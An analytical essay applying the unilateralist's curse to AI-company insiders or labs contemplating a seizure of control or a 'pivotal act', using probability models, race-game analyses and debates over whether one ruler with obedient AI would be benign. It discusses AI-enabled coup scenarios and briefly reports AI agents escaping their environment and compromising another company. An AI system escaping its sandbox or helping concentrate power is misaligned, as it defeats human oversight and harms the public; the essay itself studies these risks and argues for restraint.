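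A wider vote doesn't have to be a simple majority. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) designs a voting rule for nations that could each cool the planet alone. His nations differ in how much cooling they want, whereas the actors in the curse differ in their estimates of a common value. Weitzman proves that, in his model, the best voting rule follows directly from how harmful too much cooling is compared with too little. If too much is three times as harmful as too little, an increase should require three quarters of the votes, weighted by population, and a reduction only one quarter. He admits the proposal is naive, since nations have rarely let an international vote bind them.

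But outsiders may lack the information they need to judge. In the HIV example, the scientists can't explain what they have found without giving it away. Bostrom and colleagues suggest in an endnote that the scientists could imagine a public that already knew the secret, and ask whether a majority would want it released in the real world, where few people know it. This solves the formal problem, but someone convinced of a plan may simply imagine that well-informed voters would agree with it.

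The same 2013 version raises a danger in defining the electorate too narrowly. The bosses of a criminal cartel may believe that they serve the common good, and any of them may be able to destroy the cartel by withdrawing. Under the principle of conformity, each boss should not withdraw against the others' judgement, which would help hold the cartel together. A faction at an AI company planning to seize control could reason in the same way. A member with doubts might be able to stop the plan alone, but counting only the fellow conspirators' votes would discourage this. Counting the votes of everyone the plan would affect could instead favour stopping it.

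There is also a case for excluding some actors from a vote even if they are able to act alone. Suppose that four of five nations agree to accept the result of a vote on a climate project, and the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead with it whatever the result. The fifth would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own. Excluding it seems fairer and might encourage nations to accept the results of such votes.

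### What an insider can still do in secret

Sandberg advises someone in this position to start by talking to the others and deciding jointly. If that is impossible, he recommends working out what a rational actor would do, then picking one actor at random, and finally deferring to a real or imagined consensus. An insider who plans to seize control in secret has given up joint decision-making, and with it the two most effective rules in the table, pooling estimates and voting. Confiding in a few trusted allies is a weak substitute, because the insider will probably choose people who are likely to agree and have seen much the same evidence. Choosing one actor by lot or by height also requires some contact with the others, or at least a rule they have all accepted beforehand.

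Reasoning from the decisive case is still possible, but secrecy makes it harder. The right threshold depends heavily on how many other people could attempt the same thing, and the insider has to guess that number. An insider who wrongly believes that nobody else could do it will set the threshold at zero, when it should be about 1 if three others could. The insider must also guess why the others have held back. If they considered a takeover and thought it harmful, their restraint is strong evidence that it would be. If they never considered it, or would refuse on principle whatever its benefits, their restraint is little evidence of how it would turn out, just as silence was no evidence when every scientist always stayed silent.

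An insider can also imagine this vote. One who hides a plan because they expect most colleagues to try to stop it has already predicted that the vote would go against them. Secrecy can have other motives, such as fear of a leak or of one powerful opponent, so it doesn't prove that a majority would object. But the insider should be able to say which colleagues would approve if they knew about the plan, and why.

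Deferring to existing institutions is the least demanding option. The insider only has to leave the decision to the people with legal authority to make it, and doesn't have to know who else could seize control, guess their opinions or tell them anything. Armstrong's doubts about institutions and future AI apply less here, because a state with few rules for a new AI system may still have long-standing laws against overthrowing its government. An insider who fears a catastrophe can still take the evidence to the company's board, a regulator or the legislature without proposing to take power, and find out whether people who weren't already convinced see the same threat.

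## Whether the model fits one person or faction seizing control

Bostrom and colleagues designed their model for cases like the release of aerosols, in which several nations could do the same thing with the same effect. A seizure of control differs from such cases in several ways, some of which strengthen the curse and some of which weaken it. In a few situations the curse stops applying, although the danger may remain for another reason. Nobody has measured how badly AI company leaders misjudge their own fitness to rule, so the numbers used here to compare these situations are only illustrative. Except where stated, they are based on the basic model's assumption that errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

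### Each ruler would be different

In the model, Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative has the same value whoever takes it. This assumption is reasonable for aerosols, because a tonne of sulphate cools the planet by the same amount whichever nation releases it. But it is false for a seizure of control, where the new ruler's character, beliefs and competence would affect almost everything that followed. A leader could think, without contradiction, that their own rule would be good and any rival's terrible.

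Each leader is therefore considering a different initiative, so one leader's restraint is weaker evidence against another's takeover. Suppose the heads of two AI companies could each take power, and the second decides not to. The second leader has rejected only their own rule, perhaps out of self-doubt, and may never have considered the first leader's. In the earlier calculation for two actors, allowing for the other's restraint raised the threshold for acting from 0 to 0.54. If the two takeovers had nothing in common, that restraint would provide no information and the threshold would fall back to 0. Real takeovers would share some risks, such as civil war, so the right threshold lies between 0 and 0.54.

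Harmful takeovers remain just as likely, however. The formula requires only that each actor has some chance of wrongly going ahead. If five leaders would each rule badly, with a value of −1, and each has a 15.9 per cent chance of believing otherwise, the chance that at least one goes ahead is still 57.8 per cent. The leaders have also lost some of the evidence they could have used to correct their mistake.

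The leaders can still learn from one another's confidence. Suppose each of the five is convinced that only their own rule would be good. At most one of them can be right, so a leader with no special reason to be the exception should put their own chance of being right at no more than one in five. Some leaders might have such a reason, like a record of giving up power voluntarily, but the others probably think they have good reasons too.

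The post *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, which applies the theory to groups campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, points out that the actor's identity also matters because people who judge badly are more likely both to take a harmful initiative and to carry it out badly. If one of the five leaders makes errors twice as large as the others do, that leader is the least suited to ruling but the most likely to act, wrongly going ahead 30.9 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as each of the rest. The chance that somebody acts rises to 65.4 per cent.

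Leaders may also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. One might care most about individual liberty and another about equality or national strength. The model assumes that everyone is estimating a single true value, which may not exist if the leaders have different aims. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats this as the broader problem of imposing burdens on people who haven't agreed to them, and warns that remedies for the curse don't reliably work there. Averaging estimates makes sense when people disagree about the facts but can't show whose values should prevail.

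### Bias and private gain

The model also assumes that people are as likely to underestimate an initiative's value as to overestimate it. That is doubtful when the initiative is to put themselves in power. People tend to favour their own ideas, and *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests that the blind spots that allow someone to have an idea can also hide its flaws.

A bias of size b raises every estimate by the same amount, so that an actor's estimate becomes V* + b + d, where d is the random error. The actor goes ahead if this sum is above zero, which means that d must be greater than −V* − b. The probability of that is

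p = 1 − F(−V* − b).

With a bias of +0.5, half the standard deviation of the random errors, a random error above 0.5 is enough to mislead an actor about a takeover whose true value is −1. Without the bias, the error would have to be above 1. The bias raises the chance that a single actor goes wrong from 15.9 to 30.9 per cent. With five independent actors, it raises the chance that at least one goes wrong from 57.8 to 84.2 per cent (1 − 0.691^5).

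A private gain has the same effect as a bias. Suppose an actor judges the common good without bias but also wants power or wealth for themselves, with a weight of B on the same scale. The actor goes ahead if V* + d + B is above zero, which is the same condition with B in place of b. An outsider who saw only how often people acted couldn't tell whether they were deceiving themselves about the common good or acting for private gain.

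| Bias or private gain | One actor favours a takeover worth −1 | At least one of five does | A majority of five do |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7% | 29.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| +0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% | 17.5% |
| +1 | 50.0% | 96.9% | 50.0% |

In a note to the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues call optimism bias "unrelated to the curse", since it would mislead even a lone actor. But the two problems add to each other. Voting is also a weaker remedy for bias than for random error, because it cancels out errors that differ between people but not errors they share. A bias of +0.5 makes a majority of five more than five times as likely to approve the harmful takeover as it would be without bias. At a bias of +1, the majority does no better than one of its members.

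Bias and private gain have the same effect on how often people act, but they call for different remedies. A bias is a mistake, and a sincere person who discovered it would want to correct it. Someone who acts for private gain may not be mistaken. They can know that a takeover would harm others and want it anyway, so better evidence about the common good would not change their mind.

Bias also reaches a given size more easily than private gain does. On this scale, a private gain of 0.5 equals half the total harm the takeover would do to everyone, and anyone who would act for such a gain cares very little about other people. A bias of 0.5 requires only a moderately flattering view of oneself. Bias is therefore the more likely problem for insiders who sincerely want to benefit everyone.

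Bias can also favour caution. Many people find the idea of overthrowing a government repellent, and they may underestimate what it could achieve. Bostrom and colleagues note that in that case extra actors still increase the risk of a harmful initiative, but can sometimes usefully offset the pessimism. With a bias of −1, a single actor would miss a good initiative worth +1 half the time, while five actors would all miss it only 3 per cent of the time. The authors suspect such situations are rare.

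### When only one person is able to act

If a single company gets far enough ahead, its leader may be the only actor able to seize control. With N equal to 1, the formula gives the individual's own error rate, which is 15.9 per cent for a takeover worth −1. The leader may still misjudge the takeover's value, but there would be no group of estimates from which the highest takes effect. Such a leader could reasonably say that the unilateralist's curse, as Bostrom and colleagues define it, does not apply.

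The main reply is that this person may be the only one able to act because they were the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues remark, when they discuss who should vote, that people who thought an initiative was a bad idea may never have developed the means to carry it out. Suppose that twenty people could have built an AI system powerful enough for a takeover. Each privately estimated how good it would be to hold that much power, and only the most optimistic built it. That person is now the only one able to act, but their estimate is still the highest of twenty. On average it is 1.87 standard deviations too high, and the chance that they favour a takeover worth −1 is 96.8 per cent. The calculation should therefore count everyone who could have become able to act, including those who never did.

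This example is extreme because it assumes that views about holding power decided who built the technology. People also come to lead AI companies through talent, money and luck, and they may stand out for their optimism about building AI, which is a separate question from whether they should rule. Suppose a person's errors on the two questions have a correlation of 0.5. The most optimistic of twenty potential builders would then overestimate the value of their own takeover by 0.93 standard deviations on average, and would wrongly favour it about 47 per cent of the time. With no correlation, the chance of wrongly favouring it returns to 15.9 per cent. The strength of the selection argument therefore depends on a correlation that nobody has measured, but even a moderate one would make a lone leader's conviction much less trustworthy.

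Even if only one company has the most capable AI now, others may later have systems that are just as capable. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, predicts that other companies will soon match the model's offensive capabilities, and that models anyone can download eventually will too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased AI, points out that an insider or an outsider might also steal a leading company's system.

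Even if only one actor at a time can seize control, the total number who have the chance grows as leaders replace one another. If five successive heads of a dominant company independently judge a takeover whose true value is −1, the chance that at least one of them favours it is again 57.8 per cent. Repeated decisions by one leader add less risk, because a person's opinions are fairly steady. Successive leaders are more likely to differ, although a company may choose successors who think like their predecessors.

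A lone leader can also use timing as a test. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* notes that being the first to act is some evidence of acting too early, since others with the same goal would have waited. AI capable of supporting a takeover would probably arrive gradually, and the first person to decide it was ready might be the one who most overrated it.

### When leaders think alike

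Leaders of AI companies have similar social circles and may consult similar AI systems, so their errors are probably correlated. By itself, this correlation weakens the curse. In the earlier example of five actors, a correlation of 0.5 reduced the chance of a harmful initiative from 57.8 to about 41 per cent.

However, a common culture can also give people a common bias, which correlation does not remove. With a correlation of 0.5 and a bias of +0.5, the chance that at least one of the five leaders favours the takeover is about 65 per cent. Five people who think alike can therefore be more dangerous than five unbiased people who think independently. But a shared bias also makes the others' restraint more informative. If colleagues who are just as enthusiastic about AI still refuse to consider a takeover, an insider can't dismiss them as people who don't understand the technology.

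If every leader asked the same AI model and accepted its answer, they would all share any mistake it made, and the group would behave more like one actor. If the model tended to agree with whoever was asking, each leader would get their own opinion back with extra arguments for it. The leaders' errors would differ as much as before, and the leaders would be more confident.

Human critics are a better check if they are free to disagree, as an example in *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* illustrates. Ten organisations consider a harmful initiative, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one, so the chance that all ten judge correctly is only about 35 per cent. If criticism from inside and outside each organisation cut the error rate to 3 per cent, that chance would rise to about 74 per cent. If internal criticism alone cut the error rate to 7 per cent,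 the chance would be about 48 per cent. These error rates are hypothetical, but the example shows how a conspiracy that hides its plan from outsiders loses a check on its judgement.

### How many people a takeover requires

The curse is strongest when one actor is enough to carry out the action. But most coups have needed many participants, and the leaders of AI companies still depend on their staff. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes the one-actor case as the end of a spectrum, and gives the example of a campaign that no single person could start but any two could. Even if most people think the campaign is a mistake, two optimists can still find each other and start it.

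The protection this gives depends on the number of potential partners. The table shows the chance that enough people favour a takeover worth −1, assuming that each judges independently and that supporters can find one another safely.

| Willing people needed | Five people in a position to join | Twenty people in a position to join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 96.8% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 84.9% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 63.6% |
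| 5 | 0.01% | 20.1% |

As in the earlier comparison of decision rules, needing one partner greatly reduces the risk among five people. Among twenty, it makes little difference, because there is nearly always a second optimist. Needing accomplices therefore protects strongly only if the number needed is large compared with the number available.

Real accomplices are also less independent than the table assumes. A leader would approach friends and loyal employees first, and some might join because they trust the leader, without judging the plan themselves. A faction whose members have all adopted one person's judgement counts as one actor in the model. If each member has weighed the plan and could stop it by walking away, the faction resembles a spoiler case, and the member with the most doubts decides whether it goes ahead.

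*AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that highly advanced AI could replace the many human conspirators whom earlier coups needed. It describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to a company's next AI system and begins to use it to consolidate power. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* adds that a small group might not need overwhelming force if it could disrupt important digital systems at the right moment. An AI system that refused to help would be a check, but a thousand copies of one model would probably all refuse or all agree, so they would provide about as much independent judgement as one additional person.

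An attempt to seize control can also fail, but in the model an initiative happens as soon as somebody takes it. Suppose that each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success. The chance of a successful takeover worth −1 is then 1.6 per cent with one able actor and 7.7 per cent with five. Both figures are much lower than in the original example, but having five actors instead of one now makes a takeover almost five times as likely, up from less than four times. A low chance of success therefore reduces the danger, but the number of able actors matters at least as much as before. A failed coup could also do serious harm.

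### Fear that a rival will act first

In the model, an initiative has a value of zero if nobody takes it. An insider who expects somebody else to seize control will not value inaction at zero. Suppose a leader judges, correctly, that their own rule would be worth −1 compared with nobody taking over, and that a rival's rule would be worth −3. If the leader puts the chance of the rival acting at q, the expected value of waiting is −3q. Acting looks better if q is greater than one third, even though the leader knows their own rule would be worse than nobody taking over.

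Suppose the rival reasons the same way, and both would prefer that nobody took over. If each thinks the other has less than a one-in-three chance of acting, both hold back. If each puts the chance higher than that, both try to act first, and each one's preparations confirm the other's fear. The result is a takeover that neither wanted. The unilateralist's curse can't explain this outcome, because it requires somebody to overestimate the initiative's value, and neither did. Thinking more carefully about the effects of a takeover wouldn't prevent it, but reliable evidence of the other's intentions might.

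A milder fear can combine with the curse. If a leader sees a one-in-six chance of a rival takeover worth −3, waiting has an expected value of −0.5, so the leader will act on any estimate above that. The fear has the same effect as a bias of +0.5 in the leader's estimate. If five leaders share it, the chance that at least one of them attempts a takeover worth −1 rises from 57.8 to 84.2 per cent, so in about a quarter of cases somebody attempts a takeover that nobody would have attempted without the fear. The leaders' estimates of the threat will also vary, and the most frightened leader is likely to move first.

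If a rival really is about to seize power and would rule much worse than the insider, waiting is harmful and a lower threshold for acting is justified. The insider then has to judge both the effects of their own rule and the intentions of a rival who has good reason to hide them.

Readers of Forethought's study raised this problem in comments on the forum LessWrong. One suggested, as a cynical possibility, that leaders worried about an AI-enabled coup might just make sure that any coup came from their own side. Another agreed that fear of the other side's power can make people want more power themselves, but added that only one person or small group can win such a contest, so anyone who enters it will probably lose. This gives even someone who cares only about their own side a good reason for restraint.

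Research on AI races between states and companies examines the same fear. Building AI first differs from seizing control, but in both cases an actor may go ahead mainly because it expects a rival to. Tan's model of two rival developers, discussed earlier, includes what he calls a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which both deploy their systems even though the expected result is negative. This region widens as the possible catastrophe grows. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He attributes the difference to timing. The players in their model choose before a race has begun and can still influence each other, while those in his are already racing and assume the rival will speed up.

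One of Tan's remedies is to give the loser a share of the winner's prize. A political equivalent would be a credible guarantee that whoever gained the most powerful AI would leave everyone else's rights intact. A leader who trusted this guarantee would have less to fear from coming second. But a person who had seized absolute control could break any promise, so the guarantee would have to rest on something other than that person's word.

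Other models give more grounds for restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), governments choose between a completely safe pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and uncontrolled AI brings a loss of C. In a simplified version, a country certain to win would expect 0.85 − 0.15C from racing, which is negative when C exceeds about 5.7. A purely selfish front-runner could therefore prefer a moratorium if it trusted its rivals to observe one.

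*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) acknowledges that an actor who expects to win may rationally prefer a race, because the prize is so large. It argues that states would still choose joint restraint before they know who will win, as long as each thinks the risks of the race outweigh its possible gains. It also questions whether the winner would take everything, since several actors might develop advanced AI at about the same time, or spies might steal it. An insider's fear of a rival's permanent rule often depends on the same winner-takes-all assumption. If that assumption is wrong, the insider has more time than they think and less reason to strike first.

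Acting on the fear that a rival will seize control can also make the rival more likely to try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. That reasoning is not enough to justify racing if the other side's choice depends on one's own. An insider's secret preparations could likewise prompt a rival who discovered them to start preparing too.

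The two researchers do name the curse in a later paper with a colleague, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, which would leave the least cautious of them to determine the outcome. They also think fear of a rival's decisive lead could make otherwise careful developers cut corners. The curse and the fear would then reinforce each other, because the other developers would feel obliged to keep up with the least cautious one.

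Rendall and colleagues doubt that the best-known of these fears is well founded. They find little evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, though they warn that it might start trying if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. They add that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. An insider at an AI company therefore has reason to be wary of what people there say about rivals. Rendall and colleagues also note that an American monopoly, which some people want as protection against foreign dictators, could give power to dictators at home. Concentrating the technology to defeat an outside rival may give an insider the opportunity to seize control.

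### What existing institutions can prevent

All this assumes that those able to act face no outside restraint. Armstrong replies that institutions often deal with the curse already. Even if a single city could afford to cool the planet, he thinks it very unlikely to do so while the rest of the world objected. Governments would negotiate at length until every powerful party at least grudgingly accepted the outcome, sharing much of their information as they did so. Courts, markets and universities also make use of people's errors by setting them against one another, so society can work reasonably well without everyone reasoning correctly.

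A serious objection to applying the curse to most insiders is that other people can stop them. An ordinary employee with a mistaken plan for the world has to get past managers, colleagues, regulators and the police, who can block the plan without knowing anything about the curse.

Armstrong also explains why institutions fail in his three exceptions, starting with extreme but rare risks. Institutions learn from past problems, so they are badly prepared for disasters that seldom happen. In debates about experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, for example, scientists relied on internal reviews and colleagues with similar priorities, methods designed for ordinary research. Rare disasters also leave little data, so people have to depend on their theories and reach very different conclusions. In the model, this means a larger spread of errors, which makes the highest estimate more dangerous.

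Armstrong uses lead in petrol as an example of poor regulation. Governments in the 1920s were badly equipped to control pollution, so nobody was likely to catch the designer's mistake. He says a small company can take more chances with new technologies, because the authorities can probably deal with a harmful product later. A large technology company can reach so many people at once that a popular but damaging innovation may be impossible to withdraw. Armstrong concludes that such a company shouldn't rely on its own first estimate, but he doesn't rule out going ahead.

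Armstrong counted future AI under all three exceptions in 2016, and a seizure of control with its help would be hard for institutions to handle even though every state forbids it. Laws against coups depend on people who will enforce them, and Forethought worries that obedient AI systems could replace those people. Armstrong considers regulating afterwards good enough for small companies, but it would be impossible after a seizure of control, because whoever seized control would also control the regulators.

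## The argument over a well-meant takeover by one AI lab

Some researchers who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone have argued that the first lab to build it safely would have to stop all others from building dangerous AI. They call such a step a pivotal act. The term comes from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It originally covered any event that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects, but in this debate it usually means a single drastic action by one developer to stop the others. Yudkowsky's best-known example is an AI burning the specialised chips that other developers depend on. He has said he put it so bluntly to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

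A lab may be unable to burn chips without also seizing control, even though burning chips sounds like a narrower act. In an online discussion, one sceptic argued that every government would then treat the lab as an enemy, and that countries would simply rebuild the chip factories. To make the act last, the lab would need an AI that could defeat the world's armies, and it would probably have to become a government itself. Another participant suggested that AI-written propaganda might avoid a war, or that tiny machines could go on destroying chips indefinitely. The sceptic answered that persuasion on that scale is also a way of ruling the world, and that people would find ways round the machines. If the sceptic is right, a lab planning a pivotal act is planning a takeover.

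### Critch's case against planning one

By 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that an AI lab should forcibly stop other labs' projects. He sets out their argument in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022). AI that matches humans at everything could cause human extinction if its developers don't align it (make it reliably pursue the aims they intend). If the first lab to build and align such an AI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. The first lab should therefore use its AI to destroy the others' hardware.

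Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would say the world, not the lab, lets the other projects continue. He objects that the conclusion assumes the lab must do everything itself. Before the lab has AI that powerful, it will probably have developed other capabilities that it can demonstrate to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't thought them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

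He also argues that the intention to take over does harm long before anybody acts on it. The lab would have to hire people willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world, who would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the team grew, its members would know one another less well, and a new employee with ordinary doubts might look like somebody about to betray the plan. If the team obtained a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Departing staff would tell rival labs about the plan, and those labs would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would take more risks to finish first.

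In a follow-up essay, Critch adds that the head of such a lab would have reason to fear its own developers. People willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AI and use it against their employer, because they have a different idea of the greater good. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, recruiting for a pivotal act fills the lab with capable people who have already shown they are willing to act without others' agreement.

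A forum post called *Claim* models the fear between rivals as a game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race, and every attempt to build the AI has the same chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose each developer values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a catastrophe at −1. If the winner will shut the loser down, only one attempt takes place. A developer whose rival is already racing then adds no danger by joining in and might be the one to succeed, so racing is the better response at any level of risk. If both projects would carry on regardless, joining in adds another chance of catastrophe, and it is worthwhile only if the risk of each attempt is below about 14 per cent. A credible plan for a pivotal act that shuts down the rival therefore removes a reason not to race.

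The post's author admits not checking the results carefully, and one of them is wrong. With these values and a risk above 50 per cent, a developer who expects the other to hold back does worse by racing than by also holding back, even with a slight doubt about the other. Mutual restraint can therefore survive a small chance of error when the winner would take over, though the post concludes that it never could. The game also keeps the risk of each attempt fixed, so it leaves out the corner-cutting that worries Critch.

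### Is agreement harder than acting alone?

Critch's readers mostly accepted that planning a pivotal act has drawbacks, but many doubted that his alternative would work. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan for someone who has no way to persuade the United Nations to care. Others pointed out that the world hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists had demonstrated the danger, experts had proposed rules, and there was no huge industry to oppose them. One commenter complained that Critch lists the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He thought that aiming for a lone act made success at least a hundred times more likely, even after allowing for how others would react, but he gave no calculation.

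Another critic pointed out that "safe" can mean either that an actor is unlikely to cause harm or that harm is unlikely to happen at all. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked new tests, which prevented any harm that faulty tests might have caused, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a lab that refuses to perform a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be more likely to happen. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats inaction as automatically safe. It supports a pivotal act only if the danger is real and the act would remove it, and a lab that acted by mistake would also believe that both were true.

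One reader questioned an assumption that Critch and his opponents share, that a leading lab with safe AI would have to shut others down. The lab might instead protect people with new vaccines, deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, and help rivals reach agreements. This works only if defence can keep up with attack.

Yudkowsky objected to Critch's follow-up essay, which proposes that many states and companies build a worldwide safety system together, including devices that could disable computers running rogue AI. He asked what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the devices. He said a plan can sound less frightening just because its author has left it vague. The objection shows that a joint plan may also need force. But a treaty at least gives several parties the chance to refuse, so the most optimistic party's judgement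 doesn't automatically take effect.

Agreement looks less hopeless than it did in 2022. The commenter who had doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments conceded a year later that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, though he still expected no ban. MIRI's own governance team now favours a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as an arms control deal that would let each country take its time without fearing that the other was cutting corners.

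Some of the pressure to slow AI development now comes from the labs. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. The month before, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused part of its work on new models. These are proposals and appeals, and no treaty exists yet. But a large part of the case for acting alone is the assumption that nobody outside the lab will ever listen, and an insider who assumed this in 2022 would have been too pessimistic.

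### Who a norm of restraint binds

One of Critch's commenters agreed that nobody should found a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but thought that a good person who happened to be able to perform one should do it. People who want power for themselves will act regardless of any norm, so a norm of restraint binds only the conscientious. The commenter added that good people needn't race one another, since each should be happy for any other good person to get there first. A lab that found it could stop all its competitors would also have learned that others were probably close behind and that regulation had failed to prevent even its own project.

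A second commenter doubted this last point, arguing that an AI might need only a month and a few software flaws to sabotage its competitors, and that being able to do that wouldn't prove progress was about to become explosive. The commenter added that a sensible lab would have noticed the other signs long before.

The argument about norms is stronger, because a norm can't restrain somebody who ignores it. Laws, security measures and colleagues have to do that. But if a norm allows good people to act, people have to judge for themselves whether they are good, and almost everyone who considers a takeover for the common good will think they are. The curse is a problem among conscientious people, so a norm of restraint would be useful even if it bound only them.

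The commenter worried that a team might act before it was sure its own AI was safe, but thought the team could deal with this by weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way. It would compare the risk that its AI is unsafe if it acts now with the risk that somebody else builds an unsafe one while it waits. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get this comparison systematically wrong.

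The unilateralist's curse can arise even if no team is biased. If each team is as likely to err towards caution as towards action, the team that acts will still usually be one whose errors favoured acting.

The comparison also combines two uncertain estimates. If their errors are independent and equally large, the error in the difference is about 41 per cent larger than either one. But a team that overrates the safety of AI in general will also overrate the safety of its rivals' AI, so the two errors will partly cancel out. The team most likely to act wrongly is one that overrates the safety of its own AI in particular, or underrates the safety of everybody else's.

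This answer is weakest in the situation the commenter described, where one lab is so far ahead that nobody else could act. The curse then applies only if the same optimism helped put that lab ahead. The answer is weaker too if the teams share most of their errors, or if each has already become more cautious to allow for the others' restraint. It also doesn't prove that a particular act would be harmful. If a pivotal act were necessary, it would be more likely to happen if several teams could perform it.

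### What a single ruler would do

Whether a takeover could be good depends partly on how the new ruler would behave. In 2026 Seth Herd and a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, published a debate about AI that obeys one person or a few. Both would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed human morality instead of a particular person's orders. They disagreed about whether, if neither happened, control by a few people would be worse than control by many. They exchanged drafts for about ten rounds over a month, each revising to address the other's points, without settling the question.

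Herd starts from the claim that nearly everyone wishes others more good than harm. He blames the cruelty of past rulers mainly on their circumstances. They needed their subjects' labour, rivals could kill them and their families, and frightened officials lied to them. One Soviet official promised Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, and had so many animals slaughtered that output collapsed in later years. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get honest advice whenever he wanted it. Herd expects such a ruler to become a better person over decades or centuries of security. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, but says he is very uncertain.

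Herd's weakest premise is that secure power improves people. Nobody has ever held power of this kind, and Herd acknowledges that the psychological evidence for his view is indirect. The ruler would also have to win power first, and Herd thinks that competing for it makes people worse. A new ruler could give the AI lasting instructions before security had time to improve the ruler's character. Herd admits that leaders attract flatterers and may order their AI to flatter them, but he doubts that the flattery would last forever.

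Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, argues for judging the kind of person who would actually seize power rather than the average human. Such people are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. The note allows for something like Herd's point, since they often behave badly in order to get something, and a ruler who already had everything might treat others better.

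Herd has taken some of this into account. The remaining 1 to 10 per cent is his estimate of the chance that a truly horrible person gains control, based on the people most likely to do so rather than people in general. But someone can gain control lawfully, and Herd thinks the person who gains it will probably be the sitting American president. People willing to seize it unlawfully may be worse. If, for illustration, one in ten candidates would rule terribly and these were five times as willing as the others to seize power, more than a third of seizures would produce a terrible ruler.

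cousin_it objects that, historically, people have usually suffered more under rulers with more power and less accountability. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, which cousin_it takes to mean that the difference in power mattered more than the ruler's character. A ruler with advanced AI wouldn't need to exploit anyone's labour, but the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either, and that did not protect them. cousin_it also argues that even a kind ruler could force a religion or ideology on everybody, and that the AI wouldn't prevent this, because rulers want advisers who agree with them and would refuse one that didn't. If several such rulers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would tend to win.

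The weak point of this argument is that it generalizes from past rulers to one who has nothing left to gain. As Herd points out, Leopold wanted rubber and the United States wanted land, but a ruler with almost unlimited resources might want nothing that ordinary people have. cousin_it replies that a ruler who doesn't need people may not care what happens to them, and could create new favourites instead. That is possible, but the historical cases can't show how likely it is.

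Herd also argues that many holders of such AI would be more dangerous than one. If the AI could invent new weapons and build still better AI, somebody would eventually use it to attack, and defenders would have to succeed against every kind of weapon. Watching everyone closely enough to prevent an attack would itself concentrate power. cousin_it answers that defences improve along with weapons, so one person's AI could design a cure for a virus made with another's, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's. This reply holds only if defences work every time against weapons that nobody has invented yet, and cousin_it concedes that some of those weapons might defeat them.

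### What such wide disagreement implies

After Herd and cousin_it had read each other's arguments closely for a month, one was almost certain the outcome would be good and the other expected it to be terrible. People also disagree about whether a takeover by AI would be worse than one by a human. Forethought's note leans towards the view that the AI takeover would be less bad, but a reader commenting on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and decided that the human takeover was probably better.

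In the model, such wide disagreement means a large spread of errors. If the typical error is twice as large as in the basic model, the highest of five independent actors' estimates is too high by 2.33 on average instead of 1.16. The chance that at least one of them takes a harmful initiative worth −1 rises from 57.8 to 84.2 per cent. If the five averaged their estimates, they would approve it only about 13 per cent of the time. An actor who reasons as if their own choice were decisive should also become more cautious. With two actors, doubling the typical error raises the threshold for acting from 0.54 to about 1.04.

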